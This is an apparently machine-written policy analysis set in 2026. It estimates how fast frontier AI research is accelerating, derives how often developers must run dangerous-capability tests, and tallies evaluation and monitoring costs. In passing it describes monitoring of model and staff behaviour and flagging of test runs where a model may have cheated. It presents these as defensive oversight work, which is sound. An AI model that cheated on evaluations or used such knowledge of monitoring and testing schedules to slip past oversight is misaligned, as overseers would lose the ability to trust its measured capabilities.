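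Anthropic had been more cautious in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's risk report that month said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident of this, partly because its most concrete tests were too easy for its newest models. METR read both the public and private versions of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

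The two figures could both be accurate because they use different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with the company's earlier pace. Anthropic compared its pace in August with what it would have been without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making the company about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of double. This doesn't settle whether the August report was candid enough.

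### From eight times the code to faster research

METR's estimate relies on scores, while another approach starts with the work researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

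Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research would become if people produced eight times as much code and got no help with anything else. He began with a standard economic formula:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta} \, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and writing up results, and $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of $M$ and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of $M^{\beta}$. Kwa assumed researchers had spent half their time coding, so eight times as much code makes them $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as productive.

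This formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. But extra code might be of little use without more ideas to test, or it might replace some of the other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher speed-up |
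|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The result hardly depends on whether coding can replace other work, because researchers would adjust how they spend their time. If it can't, they spend less time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much, and they have many more hours for everything else. If it can, they spend more time coding, and a smaller hourly speed-up is enough. These differences in time and speed almost cancel when output rises by a factor of about $e^2$, or 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

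The share of time spent coding matters much more, and Kwa set it at 50% for simplicity but said he was quite unsure of it. With the same formula, a share of 30% gives a researcher speed-up of 1.9 times, a share of 70% gives 4.3 times, and any share below a third gives less than 2 times.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI might also use more lines to do the same job. The METR experiment with open-source developers suggested that it uses about 1.8 times as many, with a wide margin of error, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person began rising from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. His central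 estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Nate Rush, also at METR, finds it plausible that an individual researcher has become twice as productive, but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's formula would then give a researcher speed-up of only 1.6 times. A reader of Kwa's post who had worked in product development said that faster coding had let their team test more ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

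Even a correct figure for researchers wouldn't give the speed-up of AI development as a whole, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses an estimate by Greenblatt that the overall pace is proportional to

$$(\text{researcher speed-up})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

The table applies that formula with compute held constant. It treats every figure as a speed-up across all of a researcher's work, though staff answering a quick poll may not have meant that.

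| Source of the estimate | Researcher speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Kwa's simple formula | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Kwa's formula with Rush's corrections | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. The 12-fold figure from the staff polls would imply a far bigger acceleration than METR found, which is another reason to distrust it. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even the fourfold figure very unlikely. That figure would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

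Kwa's central estimate matches the 1.7 times implied by METR's figures, but this is weak confirmation because his estimate covers the spring, METR's covers October, and both depend on rough guesses. The more cautious conclusion is that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably by mid-2026, but the available data on code can't show whether the effect was closer to 30% or 80%.

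### The case for a slowdown

Growth in compute might slow, and Whitfill and colleagues argued in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that this would slow progress more than people expect. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms, but researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Since the time horizon and compute had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that growth in one should be proportional to growth in the other. Using OpenAI's own compute projections, they estimated that models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation would suggest.

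Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold. If training compute slowed to match, its growth rate would fall by 43% on a logarithmic scale. By a rough calculation, progress on the ECI would then fall from 14 points a year to about 8 if algorithms slowed down along with compute, or to about 11 if algorithms provide 46% of progress and kept improving at their current rate.

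Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that AI can't keep algorithmic progress accelerating without more compute. METR's findings cast doubt on that assumption, because Anthropic's models began improving faster without any faster growth in training compute. METR also saw no sign that a compute shortage would slow the company in the next 12 months. A compute slowdown is therefore a better reason to expect slower capability growth in two or three years than in the next year.

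Reinforcement learning may also be getting too expensive to drive further gains, as Ord expected. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning up to October 2026 and reported no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to that point. Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning even if overall progress doesn't slow, because AI-assisted research might find replacements for it.

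The work that AI can't speed up limits how much research can accelerate. If half of a research project is coding and the other half can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double the pace. If AI could do 80% of the work instantly, the pace could increase at most fivefold, and at 90%, tenfold. At present, the work that AI can't speed up seems to include choosing what to investigate. McCandlish summarizes METR's report as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which is consistent with the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR.

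Researchers disagree about how long this will remain true. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple model, summarised in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz quotes a much earlier forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A budget for the next 12 months doesn't require choosing between them. Automation continues to increase in both forecasts, so AI's contribution to research could grow during the year even if the last few tasks take much longer to automate.

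Developers could also slow down on purpose. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. METR finished its assessment less than seven weeks later, too soon to show whether Anthropic itself had slowed down. A safety team shouldn't budget for a slower pace until measurements show one inside the companies.

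### Three growth cases for the next 12 months

The evidence doesn't support a single growth rate, but budgeting requires numbers, so the cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They have no assigned probabilities, and actual growth could fall between or outside them. The time-horizon columns use Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 ECI points per doubling, which nobody has tested properly at the current frontier.

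| Case | ECI gain in 12 months | Time-horizon doubling time | Growth in time horizon over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 points | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Steady | 14 points | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| Fast | About 27 points | 2.2 months | 42 times |

**The slow case is 6 points**, the rate at which the best non-reasoning models improved between early 2023 and early 2025. Progress could return to that rate if the gains from reinforcement learning were mostly temporary and AI-assisted research failed to replace them. Slower compute growth alone probably wouldn't slow progress that much, since the calculation above gives 8 to 11 points. The slow case has the least support from recent evidence, but it is worth including because several researchers had good reasons for predicting a slowdown, and an agreement between developers or a new law could cause one.

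In the **steady** case, progress continues at a rate of 14 points. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models held at about this rate from September 2024 to June 2026. The rate could continue even if the causes of progress change. If the gains from reinforcement learning fade while AI becomes more useful to researchers, the two changes could roughly cancel out, leaving the public trend unchanged. Of the three cases, this one has the longest record for models of the current kind, but it doesn't account for the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic.

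The **fast** estimate is about 27 points, which is 14 points multiplied by METR's estimate of 1.9. It assumes that the best frontier models will improve at the pace METR measured at one company. METR's confidence interval gives 21 to 39 points, and its wider subjective range gives 18 to 42.

The latest public scores offer some support for the fast case. Scores rose by 11.5 points between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year. If Epoch AI's change of scoring method accounts for 3 of those points, the rate falls to about 20.

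The gain could exceed 27 points. That figure assumes that the pace has doubled and will now stay constant, but research whose results speed up further research could keep accelerating. If the pace rose steadily from 27 points a year to 40 over the next 12 months, the gain would be about 33 points, and a developer that had planned for 27 would reach that level more than two months early.

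## How often to test

A developer that tests in January and again in July compares models about 7 ECI points apart at the steady rate of 14 points a year, and more than 13 points apart at the fast rate of about 27. Whether either gap is safe depends on how close the January models were to a dangerous level of capability and how long the developer takes to run the July tests and act on the results.

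### From a growth rate to a schedule

The safety buffer, $B$, is the capability gain a developer can allow between two evaluations without risking an unnoticed crossing of a danger threshold. If capability rises by $g$ points a year, it uses up the buffer in $B/g$ years. The developer can't wait that long before testing again, because running the tests and acting on them takes some time, $L$, and models keep improving meanwhile. The longest safe interval between the start of one round and the start of the next is therefore

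$$T = \frac{B}{g} - L$$

For example, the buffer could be 4 ECI points and the lag one month. Four points is a little less than one doubling of the time horizon, by Epoch AI's rough conversion. A month covers the one to two weeks METR usually needs to run and check its tests, plus some time for a decision.

| Growth (ECI points a year) | Time to use up the buffer | Longest interval | Rounds a year |
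|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (slow case) | 8 months | 7 months | 1.7 |
| 14 (steady case) | 3.4 months | 2.4 months | 4.9 |
| 27 (fast case) | 1.8 months | 0.8 months | 15.4 |
| 39 (top of METR's confidence interval) | 1.2 months | 0.2 months | 52 |

Growth slightly less than doubles between the steady and fast cases, but the number of testing rounds triples because of the one-month lag. Models gain 1.2 points during the lag in the steady case and 2.25 in the fast case, which leaves 2.8 and 1.75 points of the buffer for growth between rounds. Without the lag, the number of rounds would rise in proportion to growth, from 3.5 to 6.75 a year. If models gained 48 points a year, they would use up the whole buffer during the lag, and no schedule would be frequent enough.

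Shortening the lag therefore saves many more rounds of testing when growth is fast. Cutting it from a month to half a month saves less than one round a year in the steady case and six in the fast case.

A developer that can't test more often can widen the buffer instead. Rearranging the formula gives $B = g(T + L)$. With quarterly rounds and a one-month lag, the buffer has to be 4.7 points in the steady case and 9 in the fast one. In the fast case, the developer would have to apply the safeguards once a model came within 9 points of the danger level. That saves money on testing, but the company loses some use of models that may be safe.

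### Compute triggers and calendar triggers

The first safety frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute, and some also set time intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

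A compute trigger automatically shortens the interval between tests when growth speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

| Trigger | Interval at 9-fold growth a year | Interval at 81-fold growth a year |
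|---|---|---|
| Twofold effective compute (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold effective compute (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold effective compute (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three months | 3 months | 3 months |

The calendar rule was the stricter one for Anthropic and Google DeepMind at either growth rate, but Anthropic later relaxed it. Anthropic (2026) reports in its running history of the policy that it finished one round of testing three days late, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It kept the fourfold compute trigger. Under the revised rules, a test would be due after six months at ninefold growth, because of the calendar rule, and after 3.8 months at 81-fold growth, because of the compute trigger. Using both rules gives a developer some protection against an acceleration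 it hasn't noticed.

A compute trigger does not shorten the lag, though. Anthropic's early policy mentioned a buffer of six times the effective compute. With a test at every fourfold increase, that left room for a further 1.5-fold increase while staff ran the tests and responded. Compute would grow that much in 2.2 months at ninefold annual growth and in 1.1 months at 81-fold.

The kind of compute the developer counts also matters a great deal. Suppose progress doubles entirely because of better algorithms, so that training compute still triples each year but algorithmic efficiency grows 27-fold. A developer that tests whenever training compute quadruples would still test only every 15 months. Between tests, effective compute would grow 256-fold, up from 16-fold at the old pace. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where METR was confident that faster growth in training compute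 hadn't caused the acceleration. A trigger based on training compute alone would have left the testing schedule unchanged.

Effective compute is meant to include improvements in algorithms, but someone has to estimate how large they are. It can also miss gains made after training, when a developer gives an existing model new tools or more time to work. Those gains were a good reason to also require tests at fixed intervals.

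### What developers require now

Anthropic no longer schedules its published risk assessments by a fixed multiple of compute. Under the version of its policy in force since 8 July 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish that analysis.

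The regular reports are too infrequent to set the testing schedule for the buffer in the illustration. Four to seven months can pass between one report's coverage date and the next report's publication. In that time, models would gain about 5 to 8 points in the steady case and 9 to 16 in the fast one. Anthropic can test more often than it reports, but the policy's protection against a sudden gain depends mainly on the off-cycle analyses. For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its determination, which may be some time after staff start using the model.

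OpenAI replaced its twofold trigger in April 2025. The revised framework covered every frontier model it planned to release and any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, even one that only OpenAI's staff would use. These rules, like the safety reviews OpenAI now requires before internal use and before release, are tied to new models, so reviews become more frequent if OpenAI develops new models more often. They don't limit how much capability can rise during one long training run.

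Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision introduced an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This definition restates the rearranged formula. A threshold set for quarterly tests and growth of 14 points a year would be too close to the danger level if growth were 27 points a year, so the company would have to move it whenever its growth estimate changed.

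The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, leaves much of the schedule to developers. Signatories agree to fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based on time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. For their most capable models on the market, they also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. A developer could meet the six-month rule whether its models gained 7 points or 13 in that time, so the protection depends on how well it chooses its trigger points.

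### When acceleration is itself the trigger

Faster AI progress can also meet a danger threshold in Anthropic's policy. The threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automation.

The second condition applies only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

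Anthropic's earlier wording of this threshold referred to "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In February 2026, the company described it as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress itself. In the formula Kwa used, doubling researchers' productivity multiplies the overall pace of progress by only about 1.5 if compute stays the same.

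Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but said the report's evidence didn't establish it. METR objected that the staff survey was weak, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before capability does.

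That review also shows how slow outside checking can be. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and by the time METR published its criticism, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

The next disagreement, over Anthropic's August report, was much narrower. Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even if they had crossed the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

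Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Even METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a range that extended well above and below 2. A rule that requires no action at 1.97 but a great deal at 2 therefore leaves the decision to whoever interprets the data.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra said that it looked as if the threshold "has already been crossed". She works at METR but based this view on reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy.

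Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In the 26 October prospectus for its planned public share sale, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the later statement is about where the company's research is heading.

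Cotra and Anthropic agree that the threshold has been met, but Anthropic hasn't said that its current models meet it. Part of the difficulty is the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. If so, some of that faster progress belongs in the baseline, which makes a doubling harder to reach. With a baseline of 14 points a year, the threshold would be 28, but if Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the threshold would be 36. METR's central estimate of the speed-up, applied to the public trend, gives about 27 points a year.

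There is a good case for basing test frequency partly on expected growth, before scores confirm it. Suppose growth rises from 14 points a year to 27, and a developer can't be sure of the change until scores are 3 points above the old trend. Confirmation would take nearly three months, and models would gain more than 6 points in that time. A developer with a 4-point buffer would use it up before confirming that it needed to test more often.

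But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement. As Zinner notes, Anthropic's filing doesn't name the future models or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them. The filing also came before Sam McCandlish's promised analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy, as ETV Bharat reported.

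Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more security work and closer monitoring. The company plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and strengthen its internal attempts to break its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap. The policy calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

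None of these measures shortens the three-to-six-month reporting cycle, so if the pace of progress has doubled, each report now has to cover twice as much progress. The policy does require outside review of a heavily redacted report, and calls for reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but only if the report covers a particular model that has crossed the threshold. A finding based on the expected pace of progress may not trigger that review.

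Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences. One could be a growth rate that triggers more testing. For instance, a developer could add rounds once its estimated growth rate passed 20 points a year, well before anyone had to decide whether progress had doubled. At that rate, with the 4-point buffer and one-month lag, it would need about 8.6 rounds a year.

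Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes possible leading indicators, including the share of AI research that AI does and how the company divides its computing power. A rise in AI's share of research could warn of faster growth before it appears in new models' scores. It would be a poor trigger on its own, because AI can take over a lot of routine work without speeding up research by nearly as much.

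A growth trigger could also mislead if benchmark scores are rising faster than AI's usefulness in real work, as Naam argues from his data. A schedule based on the ECI would then add extra rounds too early. This would waste some money, but the mistake is easy to correct. A schedule based on slow progress at ordinary work would be harder to recover from if models were meanwhile improving quickly at something dangerous.

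### Where schedules break down

If a developer tests a model only at public release, it may already have used the model for months. Had Anthropic done this, all three of the recent unreleased models that The Indian Express lists could have worked on the company's research before they were tested. Delaying a release for safety reasons makes the problem worse, because it also delays the tests.

However frequent its scheduled tests, a developer also needs to test each new model before internal use, and during training if the run is long or unusually large, because capability can jump from one model to the next. A jump like Claude Mythos Preview's, 5.8 points above trend, would use up a 4-point buffer on the day staff started using the model, even if the last scheduled round had been the week before. The formula gives the longest wait between rounds when progress is smooth.

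In its history of its policy, Anthropic says that its evaluations in one field hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

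Small errors in the buffer have large effects on the schedule, as the same illustration shows with a one-month lag.

| Buffer | Rounds a year at 14 points | Rounds a year at 27 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 17 | No schedule is fast enough |
| 3 points | 8 | 36 |
| 4 points | 5 | 15 |
| 6 points | 3 | 7 |

In the fast case, a buffer of 3 points requires more than twice as many rounds of testing as a buffer of 4. ECI scores aren't accurate enough to rule out a 1-point error, and a general score may be a poor measure of how close a model is to a particular danger. A more accurate test of that danger could save more money on testing rounds than it costs to build. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, so developers may not be able to count on better estimates of their buffers.

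In the fast case, the developer has to start a new round of tests about every three and a half weeks, but each round takes a month to run and act on. It would need enough people and computing power to run two rounds at once for part of the time, which is expensive but possible. If the lag is longer than the time it takes to use up the buffer, adding teams doesn't help, because every result arrives too late. The developer then has to shorten the tests, respond when its models reach a lower level of capability, or slow their progress.

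A thorough outside assessment can easily take too long to be useful for deciding whether a company's newest model is safe to use. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and models improving at 27 points a year would gain 5.7 points in that time. An assessment like this is better suited to measuring how fast a company is progressing. Safety decisions have to rely on quick tests, with longer studies used from time to time to check that the quick tests are good enough.

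Testing schedules are tightest when new models help build their successors. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how each faster generation leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on the next one. A waiting period sets aside time for that check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement.

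METR usually needs about 14 days to run its time-horizon tests, so a 14-day wait would leave no time to decide what to do if the results are bad. A 60-day wait would cover the one-month lag in the illustration and leave another month to fix a problem and retest the model.

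## What evaluation and monitoring cost, and what drives the cost

A developer that goes from 5 rounds of testing a year to 15 doesn't pay three times as much, because it can reuse the tasks, and the data on how long people take to do them, until the tasks become too easy for the models. It still has to pay to run the tests and check the results in every round. Monitoring costs depend mostly on how much people and agents use the models.

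| Cost | What it depends on | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Number of tasks, difficulty of building them | Capability |
| Timing people on tasks | Task length, attempts per task, hourly pay | Capability, if tasks have to get longer |
| Running tests | Number of models, runs per task, cost of each run | New models, and capability if tasks get longer |
| Checking test results | Number of suspicious runs | New models |
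| Automated monitoring | Amount of use, share reviewed, cost per review | Use |
| Human follow-up | Number of alerts | Use, and errors by the automated monitor |

### The price of one round

METR's time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks. It involves about 1,000 runs, six per task, but much of the effort goes into work other than the runs themselves. For an unreleased model, staff have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For an open-source model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because the tasks are private.

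Afterwards, language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand for review. Staff also check that the model had enough tokens to finish the tasks, since a tight limit would make it look less capable than it is. Cheaper computing power would not shorten these checks much.

The computing cost of testing AI agents varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a shared system that runs agents on nine benchmarks, from web navigation to customer service, and tracks what they cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the total cost of 242 of these runs, each a single agent's pass through one benchmark, at about $46,000. Putting a typical agent through all the benchmarks in that analysis costs roughly $800. The most expensive run, on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, cost $2,829.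 On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, the cost of a single task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it.

Those agents generally had only one attempt at each task. With six attempts per task, as METR uses, the $46,000 cost would rise to $276,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives similar prices for another leaderboard. One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images, costs over $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models.

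Small benchmarks are cheap partly because they are imprecise. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, its score will typically be off by about 7 percentage points through luck alone. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 pairs of best-value agents across seven benchmarks. In each pair, the more expensive agent appeared more accurate than the next cheapest, but in 27 of them the data could not establish that the difference was real. The paper also found that cost estimates from a sample of tasks can be unreliable, so a small pilot may be a poor basis for budgeting a full test.

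### Do better models cost more to test?

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, introduced a cost-per-task measure. This is the total cost of running a model on the company's Intelligence Index, divided by the number of tasks. The index is a collection of benchmarks separate from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The September figures in the table also come from Artificial Analysis.

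| Model | Month of figure, 2026 | Intelligence Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | June | 44 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 55 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 56 | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 62 | $3.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 63 | $2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 66 | $3.76 |

Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Claude Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. The cost rose even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. Without that cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task.

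Eight days later, though, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Anthropic's Fable models became more expensive to test as they improved, but that pattern did not hold across the whole frontier.

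These costs are a poor guide to the long run because every model in a comparison faces the same tasks, so they leave out the cost of moving to longer tasks as models improve. The benchmarks also change between versions of the index. Artificial Analysis's September revision lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score from 66 to 53, so anyone tracking these figures needs to note the version.

A developer can also save money by running a model at a lower effort setting. At its second-highest setting, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 at $2.72 per task, which was one point lower and 28% less expensive than at its highest. That trade-off is good for routine comparisons but riskier for tests of dangerous abilities.

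A METR-sized round of 1,000 runs might cost $3,760 at $3.76 per run, or $32,000 at $32 per run. If three people spend two weeks preparing and checking the runs, at $100 an hour each, their time costs another $24,000. At the lower price per run, labour is by far the larger expense.

### Writing tasks and timing people

In September 2025, METR researcher David Rein estimated the cost of the time-horizon work's human baselines (timed attempts at tasks by people) on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Speaking from memory, he put the baselines for the main set of tasks at tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands. This excludes RE-Bench, a set of research tasks of about eight hours each, which METR had paid for in a separate project.

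Rein said that creating the tasks was more expensive and difficult than timing people on them, but expected the timing to become the main cost once tasks took weeks or months. METR can write tasks from scratch or adapt existing ones. Adapting a task also takes work, but it gives more assurance that the task resembles something people really do.

Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. An extra task of that length can still be worth the money. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

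Low pay can also make human baselines misleading. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, uses an alternative definition of the time horizon: the task length at which a model and people succeed equally often. The figure is so large because Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's human baselines. METR has acknowledged that the people it timed did not have strong incentives. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. METR's usual definition is much less sensitive to such changes, because halving all the human times only halves the horizon. But a safety team that wants to know whether a model has overtaken human experts has to pay those experts enough to try hard.

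### How linear progress can produce exponential costs

Suppose a developer wants 30 tasks that each take an expert a 40-hour working week. It pays for three baselines per task at $100 an hour, twice METR's minimum. The baselines cost

$$30 \times 3 \times 40 \times \$100 = \$360{,}000$$

If task length has to grow as fast as a time horizon that doubles every four months, tasks will be eight times as long after a year. Each one would then take 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and the baselines for a suite of the same size would cost $2.88 million. After another year, they would cost about $23 million.

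By Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 points per doubling, the ECI would rise by 15 points in each of those years. Someone watching the index would see steady, linear progress while the cost of baselines rose eightfold a year. In general, if the ECI rises by $\Delta$ points, the new cost is

$$K = K_0 \times 2^{\Delta/5}$$

where $K_0$ is the original cost. The table applies this to the three growth cases used earlier, starting from the same $360,000.

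| Growth case | ECI gain in a year | Task length after a year | Cost of baselines | Full-time work per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 points | 92 hours | $0.8 million | 2.3 weeks |
| Steady | 14 points | 279 hours | $2.5 million | 7 weeks |
| Fast | 27 points | 1,689 hours | $15.2 million | 42 weeks |

In the fast case, the developer would run out of time before money. An expert would need 42 weeks to finish one attempt, during which the time horizon would grow another 20-fold, and paying a higher hourly rate would not solve this problem.

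The calculation makes two assumptions that a developer can avoid. The first is that it has to time people doing the tasks. METR already relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. Having three experts each spend two hours estimating the length of each of the 30 tasks would cost $18,000, however long the tasks were. The estimates would be less accurate than timings, but an error of a factor of two equals only one doubling, or about four months of progress.

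The other assumption, that the tasks have to keep getting longer, holds for a developer that wants to measure how far the frontier has moved. A test for one particular danger, such as whether a model can carry out a type of cyberattack, can stay the same length until models pass it. After that, the developer has to pay for safeguards rather than a longer test. A team with little money should therefore fund tests tied to a decision first, and leave measuring the overall trend to an organisation that can share the results.

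Running costs also grow with task length, but from a much lower base. Redwood Research used METR's data to compare the costs of using AI and people for the same tasks. Frontier models completed tasks at their 50% time horizons for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that share had not increased as models improved.

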